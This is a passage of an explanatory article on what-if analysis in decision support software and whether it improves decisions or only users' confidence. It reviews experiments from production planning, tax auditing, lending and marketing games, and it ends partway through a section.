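# What-if analysis in decision support systems and the illusion of control

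## What-if analysis and the illusion of control explained

What-if analysis means changing the decisions or assumptions in a model and seeing what results the model predicts. For example, a sales manager might raise the advertising budget in a spreadsheet to see how the sales forecast changes, or a hospital planner might remove ten beds from a simulation to see how waiting times change. What-if analysis is a standard function of decision support systems (DSS), software that supplies data, models or advice but leaves the decision to the user. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked whether people who use what-if analysis make better decisions or only believe that they do. They call the mistaken belief the illusion of control, a term from the psychology of gambling.

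### A model of a bakery

Suppose a bakery must decide each evening how many loaves to bake for the morning. A loaf costs 2 to make and sells for 5, and the bakery throws out unsold loaves. In a spreadsheet for this problem, the number of loaves baked is the decision variable, the quantity the user sets. The number of customers who will want a loaf is an assumption about the world. The model is the formula that connects them: profit equals 5 times the loaves sold minus 2 times the loaves baked, where the number sold is the smaller of the number baked and the number of customers. With 100 loaves and 100 customers, the predicted profit is 300.

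Now the baker asks what would happen with 130 loaves, and the profit falls to 240. With 100 loaves but only 70 customers, it is 150. With 130 loaves and 130 customers, it is 390. The baker changes the number of loaves and the number of customers with the same keystrokes, but in the morning the baker controls only the number of loaves.

Goal seeking runs the model in reverse. The user names a result, and the computer finds an input that produces it. With 100 customers, the bakery can make a profit of 270 by baking either 90 loaves or 115, though 115 leaves some waste. Excel's Goal Seek command solves for only one input at a time. Microsoft's *Introduction to What-If Analysis* illustrates it with a borrower who knows the loan amount, the term and the monthly payment they can afford, and wants to know what interest rate to look for. In optimisation, the computer finds the best input within any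 limits the user sets. For the bakery with 100 customers, the best input is 100 loaves. Excel does this with its Solver add-in.

In what-if analysis, the person thinks of each option, tries it and decides when to stop, and may stop just before trying a much better one. An optimiser searches the options itself and recommends one, but its recommendation is only as good as the model and the stated goal.

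Usage is looser than these definitions. Microsoft counts Goal Seek among its what-if tools, and researchers use many names for the same few operations. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the what-if features in 134 papers on visual analytics and human-computer interaction. In 49% of them, the user changed inputs and the system recomputed the result. In 17%, the user stated a desired result and the system searched for inputs. They include in this group goal seeking, optimisation and what machine learning researchers call a counterfactual, the smallest change in the inputs that would flip a model's output. The experiments on the illusion of control mostly concern the first and most common arrangement, in which the person supplies the inputs.

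### From planning languages to spreadsheets

Managers tried out alternatives on a screen well before they had spreadsheets. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, had marketing and production managers use a display and light pen to plan the output of laundry equipment. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* traces the term "decision support system" to a 1971 article by Gorry and Scott Morton, who wanted a name for systems that help with decisions no fixed procedure can settle.

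IFPS, the Interactive Financial Planning System, was the first commercial tool for building such systems around financial models. In *Thought Leader Interview* (Power, 2003), its creator, Gerald Wagner, said the idea came during a break in a 1975 seminar for executives, when he wrote the assumptions of a financial plan on a whiteboard as equations in plain English. Some weeks later, a student returned with a program that could solve them. Wagner's company, Execucom, sold IFPS until the mid-1990s.

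VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston invented in 1978, brought the same kind of calculation to personal computers at a modest price, and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 followed in the 1980s. The market research firm INPUT (1985) included Execucom and Lotus in the same list of vendor profiles in its survey of the decision support business. Wagner also saw no point in separating the two kinds of product, regarding a spreadsheet as a more cryptic planning language whose cryptic formulas cause programming errors.

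Wagner described the real benefit of any DSS as "thinking support". That claim concerns the user's thinking and leaves open whether the resulting plans are better. In 1988, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell reviewed the first fifteen years of research on model-based systems. They found the results encouraging but, in Power's summary, "certainly not uniformly positive".

Managers still use what-if analysis. Gathani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What-if Analysis for Business Professionals*, interviewed 22 managers in marketing, sales, product and operations, all of whom made decisions from data at least weekly and none of whom had formal training in data science or programming. Twenty of them changed input values by hand in spreadsheets to see the effect on a target such as sales. Only two mentioned Goal Seek. One said it took a high level of expertise to use well, and the other rarely found time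 for it. Most of the 22 spent between one and four hours a day on analysis of some kind.

Their models were often home-made. One marketer assumed that two paid advertisements and one website visit equaled one full "impression" on a customer, then looked at more data and added a completed video to the formula. The marketer then doubled the resources for paid advertisements. A what-if analysis on such a formula gives exact answers, but they all depend on a guess about how customers behave.

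### Langer's definition and the case of planning

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer predicted that adding features of games of skill (competition, choice, familiarity and involvement) to games of pure chance would raise people's confidence, although it could not change the odds. In one study, people cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. In another, some lottery players chose their own ticket and others did not. Four later experiments failed to reproduce the effect of choice, according to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. Clark and Wohl (2021) give the everyday example of someone late for a meeting who keeps pressing the "door close" button in a lift, knowing that the button has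 been disconnected.

Planning differs from a lottery because skill affects the outcome. A baker who understands the trade will earn more over a year than one who picks numbers at random, so some feeling of control is justified, but it is hard to know how much. On a good morning the baker can credit the plan when the weather brought the customers in, and that morning's sales alone can't show which was responsible. For this reason, TheorizeIt's reference page *Illusion of control* describes the illusion as potentially stronger where outcomes depend on both skill and chance than where they depend on chance alone. A what-if tool also seems to have several of the features Langer identified, since the user chooses the inputs, works actively with the model and grows familiar with it. This gave reason to suspect that the tools encourage the illusion, but the argument relied on an analogy with card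 games and lotteries and needed testing on people who were actually planning something.

The bakery gives the definition some numbers. Suppose that 70, 100 and 130 customers are equally likely.

| Loaves baked | Profit with 70 customers | Profit with 100 customers | Profit with 130 customers | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 100 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| 130 | 90 | 240 | 390 | 240 |

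Baking 100 loaves is the best policy, and it earns 300 on two days out of three. A baker who bakes 100 and feels 90% sure of making 300 tomorrow has an illusion of control in Langer's sense, since the true chance is 67%. A person can therefore make a good decision and still overestimate its chance of success.

### Four measures and calibration

Discussions of what-if tools often conflate four things that researchers can measure separately. Exploration is how much a person tries out, measured by the number of scenarios or the time spent. Confidence is how likely the person thinks the decision is to turn out well. Perceived usefulness is how useful the person thinks the tool is. Decision quality is how good the decision is by an outside standard, such as cost, profit or the number of flawed plans rejected.

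The first three could rise while the last falls. For example, a baker tries forty combinations of loaves and customers, finds the spreadsheet very useful, keeps returning to the 390 in the corner of the table, and bakes 130 loaves. He is 90% confident of earning at least 300, but the chance is only one in three. A neighbour with no spreadsheet bakes 100 as usual, feels moderately hopeful, and earns 10 more per day on average. Yet on one day in three, the first baker earns much more than the neighbour. A single result is therefore a poor measure of decision quality when chance affects the outcome, and experimenters need either many decisions or a known best answer for comparison.

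The second half of the 2025 interview study shows how easily different measures of a tool's benefit can be confused. Gathani and colleagues brought the same 22 managers back to try a prototype with four kinds of analysis, including what-if changes to inputs and goal seeking. All the managers completed ten set tasks in the 25 minutes allowed, using data on a company's advertising and its sales of televisions. They rated changing the inputs as the most useful technique, agreed that such tools would speed up their decisions, and reported greater confidence. The abstract's statement that the techniques improve the efficiency and confidence of decision making rests on the managers' own judgements. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers did not score anyone's decisions against an outside standard.

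Such a score might have caught one of the prototype's predictions. When the user asked for the highest possible sales, the prototype predicted $549 million, an increase of 470%, if the price of a television rose by almost 300%. The researchers themselves point out that customers would not pay that. When the price rise was limited to 10–15%, the predicted increase in sales was still 188%. One manager objected that raising the price beyond some threshold lowers demand, which a model may fail to capture. The managers still commonly decided to raise the price, and nobody knows whether that was a good decision. But they also insisted that no one should follow such predictions blindly.

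Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a baker is 90% sure of each of a hundred plans and about ninety work out, the baker is well calibrated at that level. If only sixty work out, the baker is overconfident, and if all hundred do, underconfident. In *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration*, Kasper (1996) made calibration a goal for designers of decision software, so that a user's confidence in a decision would equal the decision's quality. On this view, users should become more confident when a tool improves their decisions. Higher confidence is a problem only when it rises further than quality does, and a study can detect this only by measuring both.

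Design can affect users' calibration. Ashford and Kasper tested Kasper's theory in a laboratory in *A Test of the Theory of DSS Design for User Calibration*, comparing problems presented as text with problems presented visually. Visual presentation improved calibration when the problems were new to people, but the advantage disappeared as the problems became familiar.

### Two positions, and a question about AI plans

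The first position is that what-if tools make people more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. A group of production planning experiments from the early 1990s appeared to show this. The second position is that the tools do improve decisions, at least when the model is sound and the user understands it. Early support for this position includes *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance* (Kasper, 1985), which reports a business game experiment in which players who built their own models made better forecasts of their firm's results.

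The dispute also affects people who never use a spreadsheet. Business decisions often need an executive's approval, and Gathani and colleagues suggest that managers should be able to change the variables during the meeting so the executive can see how the forecast changes. In *Empowering Business Professionals with Interactive What-If Analysis*, Gathani (2025) describes AI interfaces that turn a what-if question typed in ordinary language into an analysis, and warns that they can misinterpret the user and give inconsistent results between turns of a conversation.

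An approver, a person who must accept, reject or send back a plan that someone or something else proposed, can put such questions to the AI system that drew up the plan. The approver might ask what happens to the delivery date if the supplier is two weeks late, or what happens if the budget is a tenth smaller. These are counterfactual queries, questions about what would happen if part of a plan or its circumstances were different. The approver reads each predicted result and then asks another question, as the baker does with loaves and customers. This may expose a flaw the approver would otherwise have missed, but it may also leave the approver more confident in a bad plan than just reading it would have.

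## The case that what-if tools raise confidence without improving decisions

The best evidence that what-if tools raise confidence without improving decisions comes from a simulated factory. In *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*, Davis and Kottemann (1994) had managers plan the factory's production both with a what-if tool and unaided, using the same basic information without the tool. The tool had no significant effect on their costs. When asked, most managers still thought it had helped, including most of those who had done worse with it. A second experiment compared the tool with a decision rule, a fixed formula that recommends a plan.

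### The factory and its three costs

In each period, the manager of the factory decides how many workers to employ and how many units to make. The manager then pays three costs:

- 64.3 × (change in workforce)², for hiring or laying off workers
- 0.8 × (5.67 × workforce − production)², for overtime or idle time
- 0.02 × (ending inventory − 320)², for holding too much or too little stock

A worker makes 5.67 units in a period at the normal rate, so 600 workers can make 3,402 units without overtime. The second cost rises if the manager plans more than that, or if the manager plans less and the workers stand idle. The best level of stock at the end of a period is 320 units.

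Because the formula squares every deviation, one big change costs far more than several small ones. Hiring 50 workers at once costs 160,750, while hiring 25 in each of two periods costs half as much. The three weights also differ greatly. A gap of 100 units between normal capacity and production costs 8,000, but missing the inventory target by 100 units costs only 200. Letting stock rise and fall for a while is therefore often cheaper than adjusting the workforce to every change in demand.

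One of the paper's what-if screens shows a factory with 525 workers and planned production of 3,419, 3,572 and 3,575 units over the next three periods. At the normal rate, 525 workers can make only about 2,977 units, so the manager has to hire. Suppose the manager tries hiring slowly, then quickly. The table also includes a third plan, which the manager would not have found through either attempt.

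| Plan | Workforce in the three periods | Cost in the first period | Cost over three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hiring | 550, 555, 560 | 114,301 | 393,811 |
| Fast hiring | 580, 605, 615 | about 209,980 | about 282,660 |
| Cheapest for this production | 566, 592, 603 | about 145,170 | about 256,800 |

Slow hiring costs about 111,000 more than fast hiring over three periods, although it looks excellent in the first. In that period it costs little more than half as much as fast hiring, and no other workforce would reduce the period's cost by even 1%. But under slow hiring the factory pays for overtime in every period, 344,700 in all, compared with 35,800 under fast hiring.

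The tool computes all of this correctly. A manager who enters the slow plan sees its correct cost, but the tool doesn't show that another plan would cost 137,000 less. Finding the third plan is a job for an optimiser. Trying every workforce from 525 to 650 in each of the three periods would take about two million scenarios, even with production held fixed. A person tries only a handful, and whether they include a good plan depends on how well that person already understands the factory.

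Even the third plan is cheapest only if costs after the third period are ignored. It ends with 603 workers, but making 3,575 units without overtime takes about 630. The managers in the experiment had to run the factory for much longer than three periods.

### Forty-five managers

The participants were 45 working managers. Each ran the factory for 24 periods with the tool and 24 without it. Some used the tool first and others second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

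The cost formula scores every plan, which gives the experiment the outside standard that the study by Gathani and colleagues lacked. Because every manager worked both ways, the researchers could also compare each manager's beliefs about the tool with the change in that manager's own costs.

The average cost was $2.68 million with the tool and $2.87 million without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Twenty-six of the 45 managers did better with the tool and 19 did worse. Before the full comparison of the two rounds, 39 said that the tool helped, and afterwards 36 did. Of the 19 who did worse, 14 still thought that it had helped. (The paper's belief tables are easy to misread, because 1 is the answer most favourable to what-if analysis.)

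Of the 36 managers who thought the tool helped, 14 had done worse with it, so the other 22 had done better. Thus 22 of the 26 managers who gained from the tool thought it helped (about 85%), as did 14 of the 19 who lost (about 74%). A manager's opinion of the tool was a very poor guide to whether it had helped them. Taking each manager's word for it gives the right answer in 27 of 45 cases, only one more than assuming that the tool helped everyone.

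### Testing the inference

This experiment's finding of no significant difference doesn't show that the tool had no effect. The average manager spent $190,000 less with the tool, a saving of nearly 7%, which would matter to a real factory. The difference wasn't statistically significant because the managers' results varied so much. The standard deviations, which measure that spread, were $6.7 million and $4.8 million, both far larger than the averages. Since no cost can be negative, a few managers must have run up very high costs, which the squared terms make easy to do. If just one of the 45 had spent another $10 million in one of the rounds, the average for that round would have risen by $222,000, more than the difference between working with and without the tool.

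The printed figures allow a rough calculation of what the experiment could have detected. If a manager's cost in one round says nothing about the same manager's cost in the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $2.3 million to a gain of about $2.7 million. In other words, the data are compatible with a tool that adds four fifths to the factory's costs and with one that removes more than nine tenths of them. Good planners probably do well in both rounds, which would narrow the interval, but not by enough. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores, it still runs from a loss of $1.6 million to a gain of $2.0 million. (With results this lopsided, all these limits are approximate.)

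The paper's statistics also contain an error. Davis and Kottemann print two different values, .019 and .109, for the t statistic, which is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. Neither is close to the value of about 2 needed for significance. But an ordinary paired test on the printed averages and standard deviations can't produce the smaller value, however the two scores are correlated. It can produce the larger one only if managers who did well in one round did correspondingly badly in the other. If the scores were uncorrelated, t would be about .15. The most likely explanation is a printing error, which may also affect the standard deviations, and this is another reason not to rely on the averages.

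The count of managers who did better with the tool, 26 of 45, is less sensitive to a few very bad results, but it is no more conclusive. If managers were equally likely to do better or worse with the tool, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The true share of managers who do better with such a tool could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 71%.

The result about beliefs is more reliable. Fourteen managers thought the tool had helped even though their costs had gone up, while only four did not think it had helped even though their costs had gone down. If mistakes in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. As a group, the managers therefore overrated the tool, whatever its true average effect.

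One pair of rounds is a small sample of anyone's planning. A manager who learned the job in the unaided round, or made one terrible decision with the tool, could reasonably think the tool useful despite the totals. The question also measured the tool's perceived usefulness, whereas an illusion of control in Langer's sense concerns confidence that a plan will succeed.

### Longer hours, but how many questions?

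The managers also spent longer on their decisions when they had the tool. Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) report in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* that the increase was significant in both this experiment and a companion experiment from the same year. If the extra time produced no reliable saving, it is an added cost that the factory's formula leaves out.

Time is a poor measure of how much the users explored. Someone could spend ten extra minutes entering thirty scenarios, entering two and staring at the results, or correcting typing errors. Davis and colleagues said it was unclear whether the added confidence came from the time people spent entering scenarios or the time they spent examining outcomes, and they proposed a new experiment to separate the effect of active involvement from the effect of seeing results. They did not report how many scenarios people tried in the earlier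 experiments.

It would be valuable to know how many plans the managers tried. If those who did worse had tried only two or three, the natural remedy would be to get them to try more. If they had tried fifty, trying more would be pointless, and they would need help choosing which plans to try. Researchers can study this directly. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, a laboratory study of how managers divide up sales effort and choose which customers to target, examines parts of the decision process, including the alternatives that people considered.

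### The companion experiment and the paper of 1991

*Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (Kottemann, Davis and Remus, 1994) reports the companion experiment. The experiment again used a production planning task, but some people had the what-if tool and others did not. In the first design, a manager who used the tool in round one might learn how the factory behaves and use that knowledge in the unaided round, which would make the two rounds look more alike and could hide a real benefit. Separate groups prevent this carryover, but because nobody works both ways, no one's belief about the tool can be checked against their own results with and without it.

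The people with the tool were highly confident. Neither of two later summaries reports that it improved their decisions, but the summaries differ on whether it made those decisions worse. Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, reports that the people with the tool did significantly worse than those without it. Davis and colleagues, two of whom had run the experiment, wrote in 1996 that what-if analysis had no significant effect on decision quality in either of the 1994 papers.

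Mathiyalakan also quotes the original paper's conclusion that people may continue with what-if analysis "despite lack of actual performance advantages". That wording would be mild if the tool had made its users perform significantly worse, so it fits the 1996 summary better, though it doesn't rule out the other version. Both versions agree that there was no gain, and that is all the experiment can safely show about performance. Unlike the first experiment, it also provides evidence about confidence.

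In an earlier paper, *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991) reported at a conference in Hawaii that the what-if tool had improved performance for about half of the participants in a simulated production scheduling task and worsened it for the rest. All but one of them believed it had helped, and the mistaken beliefs persisted despite feedback showing the opposite.

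This sounds very much like the experiment with the 45 managers. The task is similar, two of the researchers are the same, and "about half" is a fair description of 26 out of 45. But the beliefs don't match, since "all but one" would be 44 of the 45 managers, while the later paper counts 39 and then 36. The conference paper may describe an earlier and smaller group, or the same managers answering a different question. Until someone establishes which, it is safer not to count it as a separate confirmation, because that could count the same people twice.

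### Better now, worse later

In another experiment from the same circle of researchers, the tool's users even did worse over the long run. Kottemann and Remus (1992), in *The effect of planning horizon on the effectiveness of what-if analysis*, gave one group a what-if tool with a model that covered a single period, gave a second group one that covered several, and gave a control group no what-if tool.

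Both groups with a tool did better than the control group in the short run but worse in the long run. Of the two tools, the longer model gave significantly better long-run results than the single-period model.

The factory with 525 workers suggests how this could happen. Someone with a single-period model sees only first-period costs, which are much lower with slow hiring, and can keep choosing the cheapest next step while overtime costs mount. A three-period model reveals the problem. The example doesn't explain why people with no model did even better, a result that Kottemann and Remus called surprising. Perhaps people with a cost figure on the screen try to reduce it, even through changes that cause problems the model doesn't cover, while people without one make steadier decisions. The experiment did not test that explanation.

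This result supports the sceptical position but also limits it. It is the clearest sign that what-if analysis can do harm, and that the harm can follow an early success that would make a user confident. But it also means that the effect depends on how the model is built. Kottemann and Remus drew that conclusion themselves and wanted research that would give modellers practical advice, which suggests they did not think what-if tools were useless in general. Whether the tools improve decisions also depends on when performance is measured, since anyone who stopped measuring earlier would have reported that the tools worked.

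The evidence from production-planning experiments is narrower than the number of papers suggests. Davis, Kottemann and Remus, in various combinations, ran all of these experiments, and production planning was the task every time. Its steep squared penalties may make it unusually hard to master by trial and error. A formula can also find good plans for this task, which makes it well suited to showing that people with what-if tools choose plans that cost more than necessary.

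### Tax auditors and their laptops

Evidence from real work comes from the US Internal Revenue Service, which gave its field auditors laptops in the 1980s. *Use and Productivity in Personal Computing* (Pentland, 1989) draws on two surveys the agency carried out in 1988. In one, 1,110 auditors described how they used the laptop and what it did for their work. For the other, the agency inspected 1,851 completed audits and recorded which software the auditor had used, how long the audit took and how much extra tax it produced. Pentland analysed the 1,316 audits that belonged to the agency's general programme. The two surveys covered different auditors, so the opinions and the results can be compared only group by group.

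Of the software on the laptop, the spreadsheet is the closest to what-if analysis. In the first survey, 81% of auditors said they used it. In the second, only 42% had used it on any of the audits inspected, and it was used in a quarter of those audits. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, since the inspection covered only about four audits per auditor, and someone who used a spreadsheet on one audit in ten would often have looked like a non-user. Pentland also suspected that the auditors overstated their use because they knew the agency wanted to hear it.

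Auditors who said they used the spreadsheet were more likely to say that the laptop improved the quality of their work. But in the audit records, spreadsheet use was associated with longer audits and no significant increase in the extra tax assessed per hour. Word processor use was associated with more tax per hour, but Pentland doubted that it was the cause, because typing a report does not uncover hidden income. Auditors seemed to type up the cases in which they had already found a lot. One asked how anybody could send a person to jail based on 30 to 50 handwritten pages. Pentland concluded that much of the laptop's value was symbolic, in that it helped auditors look and feel professional.

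The obvious objection is that auditors chose when to use the laptop. If they saved the spreadsheet for large, complicated audits, those audits would have taken longer even without it. Pentland repeated the analysis within each of 16 classes of audit, such as individual returns in a given income band, and got the same basic results. This reduces the problem, but auditors could still have used the spreadsheet for the messier returns within a class. Pentland accepted that it would be better to assign the computer at random, as the factory experiments did with their tool.

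The survey also suggests an explanation other than illusion. In it, 71% of the auditors said they sometimes or frequently used the computer for things that would be faster by hand. They knowingly used a slower method, for appearances or because they expected the agency to make it compulsory soon. People may therefore keep using an unproductive tool without holding any false belief about it, so heavy use of what-if analysis is weak evidence that its users overrate it. Pentland's study supports the general point that perceived and measured value can diverge among experienced professionals, but it did not single out what-if analysis or measure anyone's confidence in a decision.

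### Where the confidence failed to rise

Some experiments in which what-if tools brought no gain also cast doubt on the claim that the tools raise confidence. Melone, McGuire and colleagues (1993), in *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, had people manage a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, the same number as in each round of the factory experiment. Everyone could see graphs of how the assets had performed, and half also had a what-if tool they could use when they liked. The researchers measured confidence in four ways at eight points during the run. In general, the two groups did not differ significantly in performance or confidence.

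Among the worst-performing quarter of participants, those with the tool were significantly more confident than those without it, as the illusion of control predicts. The same was true of the best-performing quarter, whose extra confidence may have been deserved. If that pattern is real, a what-if tool makes both good and bad planners more confident, and an observer can't tell them apart by their confidence alone. Because this is a comparison of subgroups in a study with no clear overall effect, it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

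In both groups, confidence was more inflated on agree-or-disagree rating scales than on what Melone and colleagues call "frequentist" measures, which express confidence as a frequency. An experiment that uses only rating scales may therefore find more overconfidence than one in which participants estimate how many times out of ten a plan would work.

Mathiyalakan describes another exception, a 1997 experiment by Marsden and Mathiyalakan in which people played commercial loan officers. Some had a what-if facility that showed how a proposed loan would change the applicant's income statement and balance sheet. They earned money for good decisions and paid to use the system. As in the factory, the facility did not improve their performance, but here the users judged its value accurately.

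Mathiyalakan's own experiment, published in 2008, repeated the exercise with groups. Sixteen students, chosen because they had performed about as well as bank staff in an individual version of the task, worked in groups of three and five. They could buy information about each applicant, and a loan that went bad cost them a quarter of the sum lent. Groups with the what-if facility finished with an average net worth of $131, compared with $174 for groups without it, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The students also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they could predict a loan default accurately. The average rating fell from 3.47 before the task to 2.97 after it among students with the facility, and from 3.69 to 3.25 among those without it. In this experiment, students became less confident in their predictions by about the same amount whether or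 not they had the what-if tool.

Mathiyalakan attributes this result to the money, because people who pay for a tool and profit only when it works have a reason to notice when it doesn't. That is plausible, but the experiment had no unpaid group to compare with. The students had also done the task before, and experience alone could have made them less confident. The lending experiments do show that a what-if tool can fail to help without misleading its users. The overrating seen in the factory therefore occurs only under some conditions, which are still poorly understood.

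The sceptics' case on performance has support from a wider group of researchers. In a summary of research on decision support systems in general, Davis and colleagues cite Aldag and Power (1986) and Goslar, Green and Hughes (1986) among those who found no difference between assisted and unassisted decisions. They also cite two studies in which the systems made decisions worse: Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1979), on marketing models, and Kottemann and Remus (1987). The same summary lists several experiments in which people made significantly better decisions with the software.

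## The case that what-if tools improve decisions

Defenders of what-if analysis can accept every result from the simulated factory and still argue that a tool helps when its model fits the task and people have time to learn it. On this view, a failure to find gains in one kind of production planning does not show that the method fails in general. Most of the supporting evidence comes from business games and marketing problems, where people with a tool have often made better decisions than people without one. In several of these experiments, the people with the tool did not seem to notice that their decisions were better.

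### Eight weeks of a business game

In *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988) had students in teams of three run simulated companies for eight weeks. One section of a business strategy course used a financial model the researchers had built in IFPS, and the other section played without it. The teams with the model had significantly higher net earnings, and their profits were less variable. They also reported considering more alternatives and feeling more confident, but neither difference was statistically significant.

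At first the teams with the model took longer over their decisions, but after the third week the difference disappeared. The earnings advantage was also slow to appear, according to Affisco and Chanin (1990), in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems*. In Kottemann and Remus's experiment on planning horizons, by contrast, people with a tool did better early and worse later. If Sharda and colleagues had stopped after three weeks, they would have recorded slower decisions and little or no gain. But lack of practice can't fully explain the factory results, because those managers used their tool for 24 periods.

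The experiment's weak point is that it compared two whole classes, so any other difference between them, such as the students' ability, could have produced the gap in earnings. The delay is some evidence against ability as the explanation, since a more able class would probably have led from the start, but more able students may also learn a game faster.

Affisco and Chanin tried twice to reproduce the result in a different game. In the first attempt (1989), they compared twenty teams and found no significant gain in financial performance, but it was a poor test. The teams didn't receive the tool, a set of eight spreadsheets, until halfway through the game. They had no training and only 30 minutes of computer time per session, and they spent much of that time working out how to use the software.

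In the second attempt, Affisco and Chanin trained eight of sixteen teams and then gave them only two of the spreadsheets, for buying materials and scheduling production. In the first simulated year, these teams did no better than the other eight. In the second year, their manufacturing costs were significantly lower. Their earnings were also higher relative to the cost of goods sold, but this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.077).

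After the game, two of the teams without the tool admitted that they had built their own Lotus spreadsheets outside class and kept quiet for fear that the instructor would penalise them. Two of the teams with the tool had printed its output only because the instructor required it, then made their decisions with pencil and paper. When the researchers counted each of these four teams in the opposite group, the cost advantage was no longer significant and only the earnings advantage remained.

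Both groupings could misstate the tool's benefit. The original one counts two teams of spreadsheet users as unaided, which could hide part of the benefit, especially since the players in Kasper's game forecast better with models they had built themselves. The new one sorts teams by what they chose to do, so a motivated team's gains may look like gains from the tool. Both groupings show no improvement in the first year and some in the second, which fits with a tool taking time to learn.

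### Models of a market

Marketing researchers have looked more closely at the model. Their early experiments used decision calculus, which builds the model from the manager's own judgement. The manager estimates, for instance, how sales would change if the advertising budget rose by half or fell to zero, and the software fits a curve to the answers. The model is no better than these estimates, but it applies them consistently.

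In Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin's 1979 experiment, people spread an advertising budget over several periods and made worse decisions after they were given a judgment-based marketing model than before. *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models* (McIntyre, 1982) found the opposite with 96 people. Those with a model made higher and steadier profits than those without one. They also felt more confident, though they predicted sales no better and were no more likely to think their plans came close to the best possible profit.

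The results may conflict because advertising in the 1979 experiment also affected sales in later periods, whereas McIntyre's task had no such carry-over. Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001), in *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*, summarise both experiments and suggest that the earlier simulated market was too complex. The simulated factory had carry-over too, but so did some of the games in which tools helped, which means carry-over can't be the only factor.

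The best test of the model's role used a true what-if tool. In *The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system*, Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1996) had 120 business students manage two brands of an electronic product for four periods in MARKSTRAT, a marketing game. Each student set prices, production, advertising and the size of the sales force, and competed with four firms with preprogrammed decisions. A third of the students had no tool. The others could enter as many marketing plans as they liked and see the predicted sales and profit for each. For half of these students the predictions were wrong by 3% on average, and for the other half by 23%, about the average error of common forecasting methods.

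Students without a tool won an average of 18.4% of the market, compared with 20.9% for those with the less accurate tool and 23.8% for those with the accurate one. The difference between the two tools is well established (p = 0.008). The difference between the less accurate tool and no tool is less certain. Van Bruggen and colleagues count it as significant at p = 0.021, but they also say they corrected for making three comparisons, which lowers the usual 5% threshold to about 0.017. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that an unusually accurate model helps and weaker evidence that a model of realistic accuracy does.

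But the students' confidence did not differ significantly among the three groups, and was slightly lower on average in the two groups with a tool. Students with the accurate tool rated it no more useful than students with the inaccurate tool rated theirs. However, each student saw only one tool, so they had nothing to compare it with.

*Effectiviteit van marketing management support systemen* (van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga, 1994, in Dutch) describes a wider project with 80 marketing managers and 160 students. The managers gained as much from the accurate tool as the students did, with fewer simulations. The project also included a system that helped people diagnose past market events but did not predict the results of a new plan. This system raised market share least of the three, with a significant gain only in the first period, but tended to raise confidence most. How useful people found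 their system depended largely on their earlier opinion of such systems and was unaffected by the results they achieved with it.

Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga (1998), in *Improving decision making by means of a marketing decision support system*, attribute the gain to users being better at identifying the decisions that mattered. They also found that people with the tool were less prone to anchoring, the habit of starting from a familiar figure, such as last year's budget, and adjusting it too little. People with a less analytical style of thinking benefited especially, although according to the Dutch article users need some minimum analytical ability. The three publications share a game, a set of tools and probably many of the participants, so they are closer to one large experiment than to three separate confirmations.

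### Fewer errors, less awareness

What-if analysis has also produced a gain in production planning, the task the sceptics used. In *The effect of interactive analytical dashboard features on situation awareness* (Nadj, Maedche and Schieder, 2020), 83 graduate students planned four weeks of production for a bicycle maker. They had to meet demand and earn as much as possible with a limited supply of parts such as handlebars, bells and tyres. Each student made one plan with an interactive dashboard, which let them filter the data and examine it in detail, and another with a dashboard that also had a what-if feature. This feature charted how many of each part the current plan would leave short or in surplus. The researchers randomised the order of the two dashboards and allowed up to 14 minutes for each plan.

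The students made an average of 2.82 errors without the what-if feature and 2.18 with it. Nadj and colleagues report an effect size of r = 0.295 and call it small. Measured another way, the difference is about half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call medium.

The supply of parts was the only constraint on the plan, so the chart probably showed most of the mistakes that the researchers later counted in the score. Seeing those mistakes would also help a planner in a real factory. But removing a shortage that a chart has marked in red is easier than choosing the cheapest of many workable plans, which was the task in Davis and Kottemann's factory.

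The experiment also measured situation awareness, or how much a person knows about the current state of the task. Four times during each plan, the researchers stopped the work, blanked the screen and asked three questions, such as how many of a certain part the current orders required. They checked the answers against the computer's record at that moment. They also tracked how often and for how long the students looked at the relevant parts of the screen. Students scored significantly lower on all these measures when they had the what-if feature.

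With either dashboard, students who answered more questions correctly made fewer errors (the correlation was −0.42 with the what-if feature). Awareness therefore seems to have been useful, but the tool helped more than the loss of awareness hurt. Nadj and colleagues worry about what happens when the model is wrong and a planner who has stopped following the details has to take over. Their experiment did not include such a failure, so the size of the danger is unknown. Some of the lost awareness may also be harmless. A student who can read the number of missing parts from a chart has little reason to memorise it, and so does badly when asked about it with the screen blank.

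### Better decisions that nobody noticed

In *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, Lilien and colleagues gave 56 pairs of MBA students two problems taken from real companies. Every pair had the data and Excel, so even those without a special model could do their own calculations. This is a stricter test of a model than comparing its users with people who have no software.

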